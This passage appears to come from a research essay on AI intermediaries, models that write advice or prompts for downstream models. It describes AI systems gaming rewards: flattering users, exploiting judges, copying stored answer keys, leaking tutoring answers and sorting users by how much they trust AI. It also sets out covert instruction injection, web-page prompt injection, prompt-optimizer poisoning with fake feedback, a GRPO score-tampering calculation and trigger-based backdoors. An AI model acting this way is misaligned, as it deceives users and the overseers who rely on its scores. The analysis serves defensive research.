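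OpenAI replaced this version of the Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The order of authority seems to be the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

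Some of the changes Mowshowitz lists are relevant to intermediaries. Manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk, and a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. The rule about limiting side effects, such as deleted files or unplanned spending, moved from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. An intermediary writing in the user's place could presumably override it too.

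The 2025 version already required a model that delegates to have authorisation before creating subagents, and to keep them within the limits the user agreed to, including any later request to stop. A downstream model has no way to check whether the sender has met these duties, and an orchestrator from another company may never have been trained on them. The operator can't always check either. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI now encrypts the instructions it sends to subagents for some models, and that only OpenAI holds the key.

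Operators could use the ranking better if they did more than paste the advice in. In one example in the 2025 Spec, a customer service assistant receives a customer's preferences as quoted text, and the developer tells it to use them for style but ignore anything that would affect the substance. The assistant should add the customer's preferred thank-you line but refuse the demand for free shipping in the same text. An operator could quote an advisor's text in the same way, with a note that it may guide the calculation but may not change which products the assistant recommends. The downstream model would then have some basis for rejecting a covert instruction. However, the operator would have to think of the forbidden topics in advance, and a downstream model that trusts its advisor less might also ignore good advice.

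### A brand, a refund and a web page

In the camera shop example, the downstream model behaves correctly under the Spec when it promotes the brand. OpenAI's own examples include a shop that tells its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's products, and the assistant is supposed to comply. Another rule bars models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers as a goal of their own, but it doesn't prevent this promotion because the model is only following what looks like the shop's instruction. Whether this is covert injection depends on what the shop knows. If the advisor's supplier has a deal with the manufacturer and the shop's managers agreed to it, the instruction is hidden from customers but not from the operator.

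Suppose an airline gives its advisor the full refund policy and relies on the advisor to brief the downstream model about each complaint, but the advisor leaves the policy out. The downstream model apologises without mentioning refunds, and customers claim fewer refunds as a result. This could well be hidden steering, but it falls outside the definition because no instruction was injected. Ranking instructions can't help either, because a ranking only compares instructions that the downstream model has received.

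If the advisor had instead told the downstream model to avoid the subject of refunds, that would have been covert instruction injection, with much the same result for customers. The distinction matters for detection because someone searching the logs for suspicious instructions might find the order to avoid refunds, but would find the omission only by comparing the advice with the policy. The airline's safest course is to put the policy directly in the downstream model's system prompt, where the advisor cannot drop it.

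In the web page case, the advisor researches products online and reads a page that contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend an extended warranty. The advisor fails to recognise the trick and includes the warranty in its advice, in its own words. The downstream model then receives the instruction as plain text in a trusted message. If it had read the page itself, the instruction would have arrived as tool output, with no authority. An ordinary prompt injection against the advisor has become a covert instruction to the downstream model, even though the advisor has no bad goal and its maker did nothing wrong.

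Rewording makes an inserted instruction harder to notice, because a command that would look out of place in the middle of a product page looks natural in a list of tips. The 2025 Spec asks models to be careful when it is unclear where an instruction came from. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell the assistant to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask whether the user really wants that. That instruction is alarming enough to prompt the question, but a model wouldn't be expected to question one about a warranty. It is also unclear whom a downstream model should ask, since its question might go to the intermediary or to a user who doesn't know that an intermediary exists.

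### Misplaced trust between agents

A downstream model could still protect itself if it judged advice by the evidence and not by who gave it. The closest large test examines the reverse relationship, in which an orchestrator decides how far to trust the subagents that report to it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator has four subagents. One subagent has a risky goal, such as carrying out an attacker's instruction, and the other three serve the user. The researchers could also change a subagent's displayed label without changing the model behind it, for example to make it look like a model from the orchestrator's own family.

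In one run, the user wanted to free disk space with a cleaning tool that would in fact delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job of running it to a subagent that falsely appeared to be from its own model family. The subagent that was actually from that family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

Mao and colleagues collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of orchestrator and supporting software, including recent orchestrator models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often orchestrators obtained the risky response. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84.0%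 of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

The 72.0% figure warrants some caution. Open contradictions seem to have been rare, since the researchers count only 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept control after one. The figure also averages over very different systems, whose rates range from 48.0% to 100%. A language model judged the runs, and its agreement with human experts on 96 runs was decent but imperfect.

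Kimi K3 had the lowest score for final harm of all 16 combinations, yet it sided with the contradicted subagent 92.0% of the time. Operators who judge a system by its outcomes could therefore miss a tendency to trust the wrong source.

These orchestrators could compare several opinions and choose among them. A downstream model usually has one intermediary and no second opinion, so it may do worse. But the 72.0% is not an estimate for downstream models, because trusting a subordinate's report and following a superior's instruction are different behaviours. The tax experiment by Asawa and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Bad advice lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy even though the model could compare the advice with its own first attempt.

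Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding the identity labels helped most consistently. Checking before acting helped only when the supporting software passed enough evidence back to the orchestrator. Hiding labels would do little for a downstream model, because its trust depends on where the text arrives and would be the same if the advisor were anonymous.

### Corrupting the process that writes the prompt

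An attacker may be able to plant instructions without touching the intermediary, by tampering with the data used to improve its prompts. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this on prompt optimizers in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*. Their attacker could influence the queries used for improvement and, in some experiments, the scores, but could not change any model's weights or the optimizer's software. Both kinds of access are realistic. A company might improve its prompt using customer queries that its staff never read, for privacy reasons, or it might get its scores from an outside service.

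GPT-4.1 both answered the queries and revised the prompt, using TextGrad, the method that passes written criticism back to the prompt. Each run started from a one-line prompt asking for a helpful assistant and lasted 50 steps, with ten queries per step. In most of the experiments, the queries came only from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 100 for training and 300 held back for testing. A classifier and some fixed rules then measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests that GPT-4.1 answered harmfully. Zhao and colleagues defined the change as

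$$\Delta \text{ASR} = \max(\text{ASR}_1, \dots, \text{ASR}_N) - \text{ASR}_0$$

where $\text{ASR}_0$ is the rate with the starting prompt and $N$ is the number of steps. They used the maximum because an operator might stop at any step and deploy whatever prompt had emerged. This is suitably cautious, but it exaggerates small changes. With 300 requests and a true rate of 7%, a single measurement is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the highest of 50 measurements would come out around three points too high even if no prompt had any effect.

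| What the attacker controlled | Score given to the optimizer | Change in ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Helpfulness | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Queries | Helpfulness, from a different rating model | +0.16 | 0.24 |
| Queries | Correctness | +0.18 | 0.27 |
| Queries and scores | Harmfulness | +0.48 | 0.54 |
| Queries and scores, with the optimizer Trace | Harmfulness | +0.45 | 0.53 |
| Queries with fake feedback | Helpfulness | +0.23 | 0.30 |
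| Queries with fake feedback | Correctness | +0.48 | 0.56 |
| Fake feedback, 10% of queries harmful | Helpfulness | +0.10 | 0.18 |
| Fake feedback, with the highlighting defence | Helpfulness | +0.07 | 0.15 |

The starting rate was 0.07 or 0.08 in every run, and small mismatches between the columns come from rounding.

When the optimizer was instructed only to improve helpfulness, harmful queries alone did not corrupt the prompt. After the first batch, the optimizer even rewrote the prompt to put safety first. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the scoring prevented the corruption. The scores came from a model that imitates human ratings, and people who rate answers for helpfulness may well give dangerous ones low scores.

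They therefore tried two scores that seemed less tied to safety. One was the same rating model's score for correctness, which raised the attack success rate by 0.18 even though the attacker controlled only the queries. A refusal contains little that a rater could call correct, so a prompt that produces fewer refusals may score higher. An operator could easily choose correctness as a neutral measure of quality without realising that the helpfulness score had helped keep the model safe.

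When the attacker controlled the scores, GPT-4.1 still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm. It could not tell this from the numbers alone, and it followed them. At the worst step, it answered about 160 of the 300 test requests harmfully, compared with about 20 at the start. Trace revises prompts quite differently but gave nearly the same result, so the weakness is not limited to TextGrad.

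A bad system prompt was enough to make GPT-4.1 comply with more than half of HarmBench's requests, although OpenAI's ranking of instructions should have limited the damage. Under that ranking, a system prompt cannot override root rules, which cover most of those requests. GPT-4.1 predates the October 2025 Spec, and newer models may resist better, but OpenAI conceded in that version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

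### Fake feedback and the highlighting defence

Controlling the scores is hard for an attacker, so Zhao and colleagues also tested one who could only submit queries, as any customer can. This attacker added fake ratings to the queries, which the optimizer could mistake for real ones, to make harmful answers seem to have scored well. The real scores still measured helpfulness, and the attacker could not see them. To choose the queries, the attacker needed to know roughly which requests were likely to get harmful answers, which it could learn by trying the public system.

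This raised the attack success rate by 0.23. Combined with the correctness score, fake feedback raised it by 0.48, to the highest rate in the study and slightly above the rate achieved with full control of the scores. If the operator had chosen a vulnerable score, a customer could therefore do as much damage as someone who had broken into the scoring service.

The attack lowered the average helpfulness score over the run to 0.57, compared with 0.61 without fake feedback, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that operators could watch for such a drop. But when only 10% of the queries were harmful, the average was 0.60. The mix of queries was different, so the comparison is loose, but the drop may be harder to notice when the attack is more realistic. Operators also can't count on seeing harm build up steadily. The attack success rate rose in 44% of steps with fake feedback, compared with 49% in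 the run with harmful queries alone, so the high peak with fake feedback must have come from larger jumps.

In a simple defence called *highlighting*, the software marks where each customer's query begins and ends, so that the optimizer can identify a fake rating as part of the query. With this defence, the increase fell from 0.23 to 0.07, and the average helpfulness score returned to 0.61. Some of the remaining 0.07 could be noise, because the maximum inflates small changes. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly advises developers to put untrusted text in marked blocks, because a model may otherwise find it extremely difficult to distinguish from the developer's own instructions.

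An attacker who guesses the highlighting markers could imitate them, unless the software also strips or alters any markers that appear inside a query. Highlighting also doesn't protect against a corrupted score, because a false number from the scoring service arrives exactly where a true one would. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent scores and investigating when the scores disagree, but did not test this.

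### Training only on harmful queries

Most of these runs used training data unlike any ordinary company's. A camera shop's customers, for example, rarely ask for anything dangerous. An optimizer trained on so few harmful requests may not add safety rules, so the reassuring result for harmful queries alone might not hold. But ordinary queries would also weaken the attack, because harmful answers would be rewarded less often.

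The run with 10% harmful queries was meant to settle this. With ten queries per step, about one query in each step was poisoned, and the attack success rate still rose by 0.10. But Zhao and colleagues compare this with the run in which every query was harmful and none contained fake feedback. They do not report a run with the same 10% mix and no fake feedback, so the increase could come partly from the change in the mix and partly from taking the maximum.

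HarmBench also measures only whether a model answers requests it should refuse, so a prompt that favoured one camera brand or discouraged refunds would not change the attack success rate. The experiments show that an attacker can make a prompt broadly unsafe, but not that the same method could insert a particular commercial preference, which would be much harder to notice.

The worst prompts in the study were easy to notice. One instructed the model to set aside its safety rules, and another to keep refusals to a minimum. They would be covert only if the operator deployed them without reading them, which could happen at a company that automates the whole process and looks only at the scores. Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026) found in *CPInj* that when several parties jointly improve a prompt, malicious participants can contaminate it in ways that existing defences do not reliably stop.

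### What carries over to trained intermediaries

Zhao and colleagues did not train an intermediary, so their numbers do not apply directly to one, but corrupted scores are very likely dangerous there too. A prompt optimizer reads its scores and can apply some judgement, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done when it added safety rules. Training instead updates an intermediary's weights by arithmetic, which can greatly magnify a small falsehood in the scores.

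Suppose an intermediary writes eight pieces of advice for one query and all eight deserve the same score. GRPO should learn nothing from them. Now suppose an attacker adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the score of the one text that mentions a certain brand. The group's mean rises by $\varepsilon/8$, and its standard deviation goes from zero to $\varepsilon\sqrt{7}/8$. The advantage of the brand-mentioning text is therefore

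$$A = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon/8}{\varepsilon\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The size of the falsehood cancels out, so adding 0.001 to a score on a scale from 0 to 1 pushes the intermediary towards the brand exactly as hard as adding 0.5. That push is also stronger than the one from a real success in the earlier tax example, where the advantage was about +1.7. Yet the extra 0.001 raises the group's average score by little more than 0.0001, which no one watching a chart would notice.

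This works only when the genuine scores are tied or nearly tied. If some pieces of advice are better than others, the true differences outweigh a tiny bonus. Ties are common when the downstream model finds a question very easy or hopelessly hard. The filter that Singhal and colleagues used, which kept only questions where a good prompt made a difference, should therefore reduce the risk, although they introduced it for another reason. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so they would not magnify the bonus. All this follows from the formula, but no one has tested whether an attacker could exploit it in a real training run.

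Fake feedback carries over less well to this setting. In GRPO, the scores reach the update as numbers, separately from the text, so a false rating written by a customer can't be mistaken for a real score. It could still affect the update if a language model does the scoring and believes what it reads. It might also mislead an intermediary like the one in RLPE, which reads ten traces that show whether each answer was correct. If the intermediary encountered false marks during training, the reward would discourage it from trusting them, because prompts based on them would usually work less well, but nothing corrects it after training.

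The damage would also be harder to undo if corrupted scores had changed a per-query intermediary's weights. An operator who finds a corrupted reusable prompt can read it, delete it and return to an earlier one. Changed weights may affect only the advice for certain queries, and deleting one piece of that advice doesn't fix the weights. The operator would have to retrain from a clean copy, or return to an earlier version if anyone knew when the tampering began.

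### Backdoored intermediaries

Many operators will use an intermediary that someone else has trained, because a model with 7 or 9 billion parameters is easy to download and can direct much larger ones. The operator then depends on everyone who took part in its training. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone plants in a model's weights and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored advisor might give honest help with almost every query but insert a covert instruction whenever a customer mentioned a certain company's name.

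An attacker can plant a backdoor in an ordinary language model by corrupting a small share of its training data. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrupting about 1% of the human feedback used in training doubled a model's toxicity whenever trigger words appeared. Other studies they cite found that a small share of poisoned examples could plant lasting backdoors in models trained to follow instructions. The backdoored models in this research answered users directly rather than writing instructions for a second model, so the research is only indirect evidence about intermediaries. But an intermediary is also an ordinary language model trained by similar methods, and there is no obvious reason it would be immune. For the attack to work through an intermediary, the downstream model must also follow the planted instruction.

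Standard testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one query in 10,000, an operator who tests 1,000 typical queries has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 queries, and someone would still have to recognise that one piece of advice as unusual. Testing the downstream model separately would not help, because nobody has tampered with its weights.

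Attacking through an intermediary can also give the operator a chance to intervene. A backdoored model that answers users directly can go from trigger to harmful answer in one step, but a backdoored intermediary that relies on covert instructions has to write them in language the downstream model will understand, and that text passes through the operator's own system first. For example, a camera shop that hosts its own advisor could automatically hold back any advice that names a brand the customer did not mention.

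## How reward alone can teach an intermediary to manipulate

An intermediary can learn unwanted steering even if nobody has tampered with it. *Manipulation* here means raising the score by getting the downstream model, or a user, to behave in a way the operator would object to. The argument that reward alone can teach this has four premises:

1. Training scores the downstream model's output, not the intermediary's text.
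2. The score is an imperfect measure of what the operator wants.
3. Some texts raise the score by exploiting that imperfection.
4. Training makes the texts that raise the score more likely.

If all four hold, an intermediary can learn to cause behaviour that nobody wanted, even if it has no goal of its own and doesn't understand the flaw. Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that keeping whatever scores highest can be enough to make a scorer's mistakes more common. The argument shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on the reward and the training.

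### An advisor that learns to flatter

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. A company runs an assistant that reviews business plans, six in ten of which are sound. An advisor model reads each plan and tells the downstream model how to respond. The advisor sometimes requests a frank review and sometimes a flattering one. Another model, trained on past users' ratings, predicts how satisfied the user will be on a scale from 0 to 1, and this prediction is the reward.

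| | Frank advice | Flattering advice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction when the plan is sound | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Satisfaction when the plan is unsound | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Share of users with an unsound plan who fix it | 50% | 10% |

Flattery raises average satisfaction from 0.70 to 0.86, but fewer users fix unsound plans. Of 1,000 users, 400 have an unsound plan, and 200 of them fix it after frank advice, compared with only 40 after flattering advice.

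In one step of GRPO on an unsound plan, the advisor might write six frank texts and two flattering ones. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so each flattering text has an advantage of about +1.7 and each frank one about −0.6. These are the same values as in the earlier tax example, so training pushes this advisor towards flattery as strongly as it pushed the other towards correct tax advice.

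On a sound plan, all eight texts score 0.9 and the advisor learns nothing. The pressure to flatter therefore comes entirely from the unsound plans, whose authors most need to hear the truth. The advisor might come to flatter every plan, or only the unsound ones. Its advice might be only to open with the plan's strengths and keep an encouraging tone. An employee who read that advice would have to study the plan to see anything wrong.

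The company could also measure how many users fix an unsound plan and include that figure in the reward. With these numbers, frank advice would earn the higher reward only if the new measure had more than half the total weight.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise describes a choice developers make, and they can choose differently. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write hints for another model that is stuck on a problem. The hint writer sees the correct solution during training and could easily succeed by giving it away, so any hint that leaks the answer or a key calculation gets a fixed penalty. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) goes further and limits the advisor to a form whose fields and allowed values the developers set in advance. This leaves the advisor little room to manipulate anyone, though it also limits how much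 it can help. Penalties on free text are weaker protection because they cover only what the developers thought of, so a penalty for leaking answers would not stop the business advisor from flattering.

A stronger objection is that many tasks have answers that a program can check. An advisor can't flatter a program that compares a tax figure with the correct one, and its surest way to earn the reward is to help the downstream model get the tax right. This greatly reduces the risk in the main experiments by Asawa and colleagues, but doesn't remove it, because a correct answer can have side effects that the program doesn't check. The prompt by Singhal and colleagues that banned expressions of doubt came from training on this kind of checkable problem.

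Correct answers can also come from bad methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to guess and check on science problems because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by searching. In programming, checks are often incomplete. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between scores on public tests, which guide the optimization, and scores on private tests widens as optimization continues.

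An imperfect score is not always exploitable. A scorer that gives every answer 0.1 too much still ranks them correctly, and Wahi points out that selecting the best-scoring answer then does no harm. A flaw matters only if it puts a worse answer above a better one. In the business example, the scorer could overrate every review without causing trouble, as long as it didn't rate flattery above honesty.

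The third premise is also open to doubt, because an intermediary can exploit the score only through the downstream model, and a well-trained model might refuse an instruction to fake a test result. Such refusals hinder crude cheating much more than they hinder flattery, false confidence or the strategic use of a judge's favourite phrases, because the intermediary can get those by requesting changes of tone or wording, which models routinely make.

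### Whether training finds the exploit

The best objection to the fourth premise is that training starts from a model that writes ordinary language. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen texts that the model actually produces, so an exploit it never tries is harmless. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea on a small model that solved maths problems itself, with another language model as the only judge of its answers. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues defined a loophole's *exposure* as

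$$E = N\,\hat{p}\,f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting model's responses that use the loophole, and $f$ is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is thus the number of undeserved rewards to expect per step at the start.

Only 19 of the untouched model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 types of absurd answer, and it did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 training steps. The researchers then planted all 14 types in the starting model at different rates and trained it again. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs, and in all 12 it first learned the loophole with the highest exposure. Choosing the loophole that the judge accepted most often would have correctly predicted the first one in only six of those runs. The model never learned to exploit a loophole with an exposure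 below 1.92.

So the objection works well against bizarre exploits, at least over a few hundred steps, though it can fail even there. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed into empty openers such as "Thought process:", which a much larger judge kept rewarding. The objection does little against flattery, which language models already produce. With 256 texts per step, an advisor that flattered in only 2% of them would write about five flattering texts each step. If the scorer favoured them all, that would be an exposure of 5, well above the lowest level at which a loophole took hold. The threshold might be different for a model that writes advice, but training should still be most likely to find exploits that look like normal advice.

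Problem difficulty also mattered. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems, where most honest answers also earn a reward, so a cheat gains little by comparison. On hard problems, a successful cheat may be the only rewarded answer in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large. This is slightly worrying because people have the most reason to train an intermediary where the downstream model often fails.

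### Exploiting the scorer, the user or the downstream model

A model exploits the scorer when it gets a higher score than its output deserves, for example by using words that a judge likes. A more accurate scorer would fix this. In the flattery example, however, the scorer may be perfectly accurate, because users really are more satisfied. The advisor exploits the user's liking for praise, and the company can fix that only by rewarding something other than satisfaction.

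An intermediary exploits the downstream model when its text works through pressure, false claims or misplaced trust. This can happen even when the final output is exactly what the operator wanted. For example, an advisor could learn that a model does tax work more carefully when told, falsely, that a mistake will get someone fired. The returns would be correct and no user would be harmed, but the operator would be running an advisor that had learned to lie to another model, and it might lie just as readily when the results were worse.

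One text can do several of these things at once. The distinction is still useful, because an operator who fixes a faulty judge may wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

### Observed cases among prompt writers

The clearest cases of exploiting a scorer come from prompt optimizers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt improvement for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one case, a judge compared the reviewing model's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer changed the reviewing model's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model became no better at finding defects in contracts.

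Another of Wahi's cases was cruder. An optimizer revising the prompt of a model that graded code from 1 to 5 replaced the entire grading guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the model's replies, so it silently filled in a 3 for every grade. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference grades than the original output, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the placeholder prompt. A person eventually caught the problem, which would have been immediately obvious to anyone reading the prompt.

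Some proposed prompts also told the downstream model to read files or run commands. Such instructions can be innocent, but in early test runs of the same project, models with access to files found stored answer keys and copied from them. They scored 100% on a contract test, while the same setup without file access scored 68.1%. Wahi's system therefore automatically rejects prompts that tell the model to read files or run commands, which it did three times in roughly 50 rounds of optimization. These are one engineer's reports on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

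*PrefPO* (2026), a paper from the software company Distyl, gives a rough measure of how often this happens. Distyl used TextGrad and its own optimizer, PrefPO, to improve prompts for 148 tasks with precise requirements. One task required at least 50 sentences, but TextGrad's prompt required 65, which made success more certain but gave users a longer text than they had asked for. Other prompts banned many more words than the task did. A language model acting as judge found signs of such "prompt hacking" in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. Distyl has an interest in the comparison, and a margin of 15 sentences seems harmless. Still, these prompts changed the output in ways that nobody had requested, and most readers would have found the prompts sensible.

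### A tutor that gives away the answer

The closest experiment with a trained writer comes from *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train tutor models that talk a student through a maths problem. The student was a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, so the tutor was in effect a per-query intermediary, and its reward was the student's improvement. The obvious way to exploit this reward is to tell the student the answer. An earlier project, *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), found that the models that raised the student's success the most also tended to leak solutions. That project based its reward on testing the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so telling the student the answer was the easiest way to score.

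Macina and colleagues tried to remove that incentive. After each conversation, the student attempted a new but similar problem and could see only its own messages, not the tutor's. The reward was zero or negative unless the student did better than before. Another language model checked each conversation, and the tutor received a penalty if it had said anything false or given away the solution.

Without these two checks, a 4-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with them. The student's improvement was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Giving the answer no longer raised the score, but it didn't lower it, so training left the habit in place. An intermediary can keep an unwanted behaviour because the reward doesn't penalise it, even if it hasn't found an exploit. The remaining 31% shows that checking the text directly is only a partial remedy.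 Macina and colleagues trained one tutor per version, so chance could account for some of the gap.

Training also made the largest tutor completely stop asking students to work independently, which teachers do because it helps students over many problems. The reward covered only one problem and its follow-up, so it did not include that longer-term benefit. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the same tutor's moves, although they were not part of the reward. Neither change would be visible in the student's test scores.

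### Learning to persuade another model

There is less evidence that intermediaries learn to exploit weaknesses of the downstream model. One experiment shows that a model can learn to do this when someone deliberately trains it to. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to play a student who tries to get answers out of tutor models. It learned to use emotional manipulation and persuasion, and it beat the best hand-written attacks on every tutor tested, succeeding 70% of the time against one of them. The researchers had trained it only on school maths, but it used the same tactics on programming and multiple-choice questions.

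Another experiment produced manipulation that nobody intended. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve problems, with a reward based on how a second model answered questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the first model had learned to make the second answer "Yes" to questions about wrong solutions. It seems to have exploited a general tendency to agree. The second model was a judge, not a downstream model, but the learning problem is much the same because in both cases training rewards a text for the reaction it gets from a fixed model. Adding known answers for just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse, so even a few reliable checks may help a lot.

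The advisor experiments by Asawa and colleagues are evidence on the other side. Some of those advisors were trained on a language model's judgments, a kind of reward that an intermediary might exploit. One task was to explain maths solutions in each student's preferred style, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. The advisor scored 0.948 out of 1 without making the downstream model's maths less accurate. The tax advisor, trained with GPT-4.1 mini, also raised the accuracy of the newer GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%. Advice that relied on a weakness specific to GPT-4.1 mini would probably have helped GPT-5.2 less.

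### Prompts that describe the exploit

In all these cases, someone had to notice that the score was misleading. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll asked whether a prompt optimizer would reveal its exploit by writing it into the prompt. They did the work in the summer of 2025 at MATS, an AI safety research training programme. They built three environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In each one, they trained a model's weights by reinforcement learning and, separately, optimized a system prompt with GEPA.

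| Environment | Task | Behaviour that the flaw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, half with a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint whenever there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to simulated users with false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Linking words through common phrases, then criticising each link | Insisting that every link is sound, because the grader reads the criticism |

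A large majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploitation strategy. In all three environments, the written reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the strategy less consistently than GEPA's prompts did at similar rates of exploitation.

The difference was clearest for sycophancy. One GEPA prompt told the model to search its notes on the user for signs of trust or scepticism. If the user usually checked advice with professionals, the model was to attribute the user's belief to stress or a trick of perception. If the user followed advice without checking it, the model was to confirm the belief as fact. The models trained by reinforcement learning also adapted their responses to the user's trust, but their reasoning only sometimes showed that they thought the belief was false and very rarely mentioned that trust.

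The comparison somewhat favours the prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can exploit the reward without thinking it through in writing. Cheating on a programming test usually takes some planning, which tends to show in what the model writes. But flattery and false confidence don't need planning, and they are also the behaviours an advisor on a consumer product would be most likely to learn.

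### Removing the exploit from the prompt

An operator who can read an exploit in a prompt can also delete it. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic way to cut the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. In the sycophancy prompt, this removed rules about bold type and greetings and left the sorting of users easy to see. They also tested what they call *sanitising*, in which a language model removes the instructions that describe an exploit and keeps the rest. They tested the two methods separately, but an operator could combine them.

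Sanitising generally lowered the rate of exploitation and raised the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted. As intended, it also lowered the flawed reward used for optimization. An operator who sees only the flawed reward will therefore think that sanitising made the prompt worse, and one who restarts the optimizer with the same reward will probably get the exploit back.

In a few cases, sanitising the prompt reduced exploitation but did not stop it. The sanitising model had deleted the main description of the exploit but left *remnants*, other parts of the prompt that still encouraged it. Some were examples of the bad behaviour. In the exam environment, a hint could be a script that seemed to grade the answer. A line describing the model as a logic engine that works with such scripts made it copy the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy environment, advice to use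 technical jargon, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance", tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot such passages, since each optimization run produces only one prompt. That seems right for the jargon, which looks odd in advice for troubled users. The "logic engine" description would be harder to spot, because people often open prompts that way. When an intermediary writes a new prompt for each query, there is no single text to check.

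A prompt that shows no sign of an exploit is weak evidence that the reward is sound, because the downstream model may already use the exploit without being told to. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before any optimization, although its instructions asked for "a ruthlessly critical eye". The optimizer therefore didn't need to tell it to hide flaws. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the instructions before the environment was a useful test.

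In two of the three environments, no GEPA prompt earned as much reward as the model trained by reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing GEPA examples from a *teacher*, a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This helped even when the examples contained only the teacher's answers, without its reasoning, so GEPA can put part of what the teacher learned into words. An operator could run GEPA on the reward planned for an intermediary, read the resulting prompt, and fix the reward before training begins. The remaining gap is a reason for caution, because the operator would miss a strategy that is hard to put into words.

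### Why an untrained writer stays readable

Biddulph and Carroll never got a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one from this kind of optimizer unless someone specifically trains the writing model to produce unreadable prompts. GEPA doesn't train that model. It uses scores to choose which prompts to keep, but the scores never change how the model writes. The model forms an idea of what the reward favours and expresses it in the same English it would use for anything else.

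A trained intermediary is a borderline case. It doesn't strictly meet the condition, because nobody trains it to be unreadable. But training does change how it writes, and the usual reward does nothing to keep its text clear. Biddulph and Carroll propose reinforcement learning for the model that writes the prompts, as one way to catch up with ordinary training. That would turn their optimizer into a trained intermediary and could weaken the readability that makes it useful. RLPE's public prompt stayed readable, so this loss is not inevitable.

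Readable text may not be enough to reveal manipulation. A GEPA prompt serves every user, so the rule for telling trusting users from sceptical ones has to appear in it. A per-query intermediary would read each user's history and write only its conclusion. For a trusting user, it might tell the downstream model that the user's worry is well founded and calls for practical advice. For a sceptical user with the same worry, it might say that the evidence is weak. Both texts would be clear, and either could pass for an honest opinion. The rule would exist only in the intermediary's weights, and an operator would have to compare the two texts to suspect it.

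## Prompts whose effect does not come from their meaning

Comparing an intermediary's texts for two users shows how their meanings differ, but not what the exact wording contributes. That contribution is the prompt's residual effect, the part that rewording removes. Let $B(p)$ measure the downstream model's behaviour under prompt $p$, and let $\mathcal{R}(p)$ be the set of rewordings with the same plain meaning. The residual effect is then

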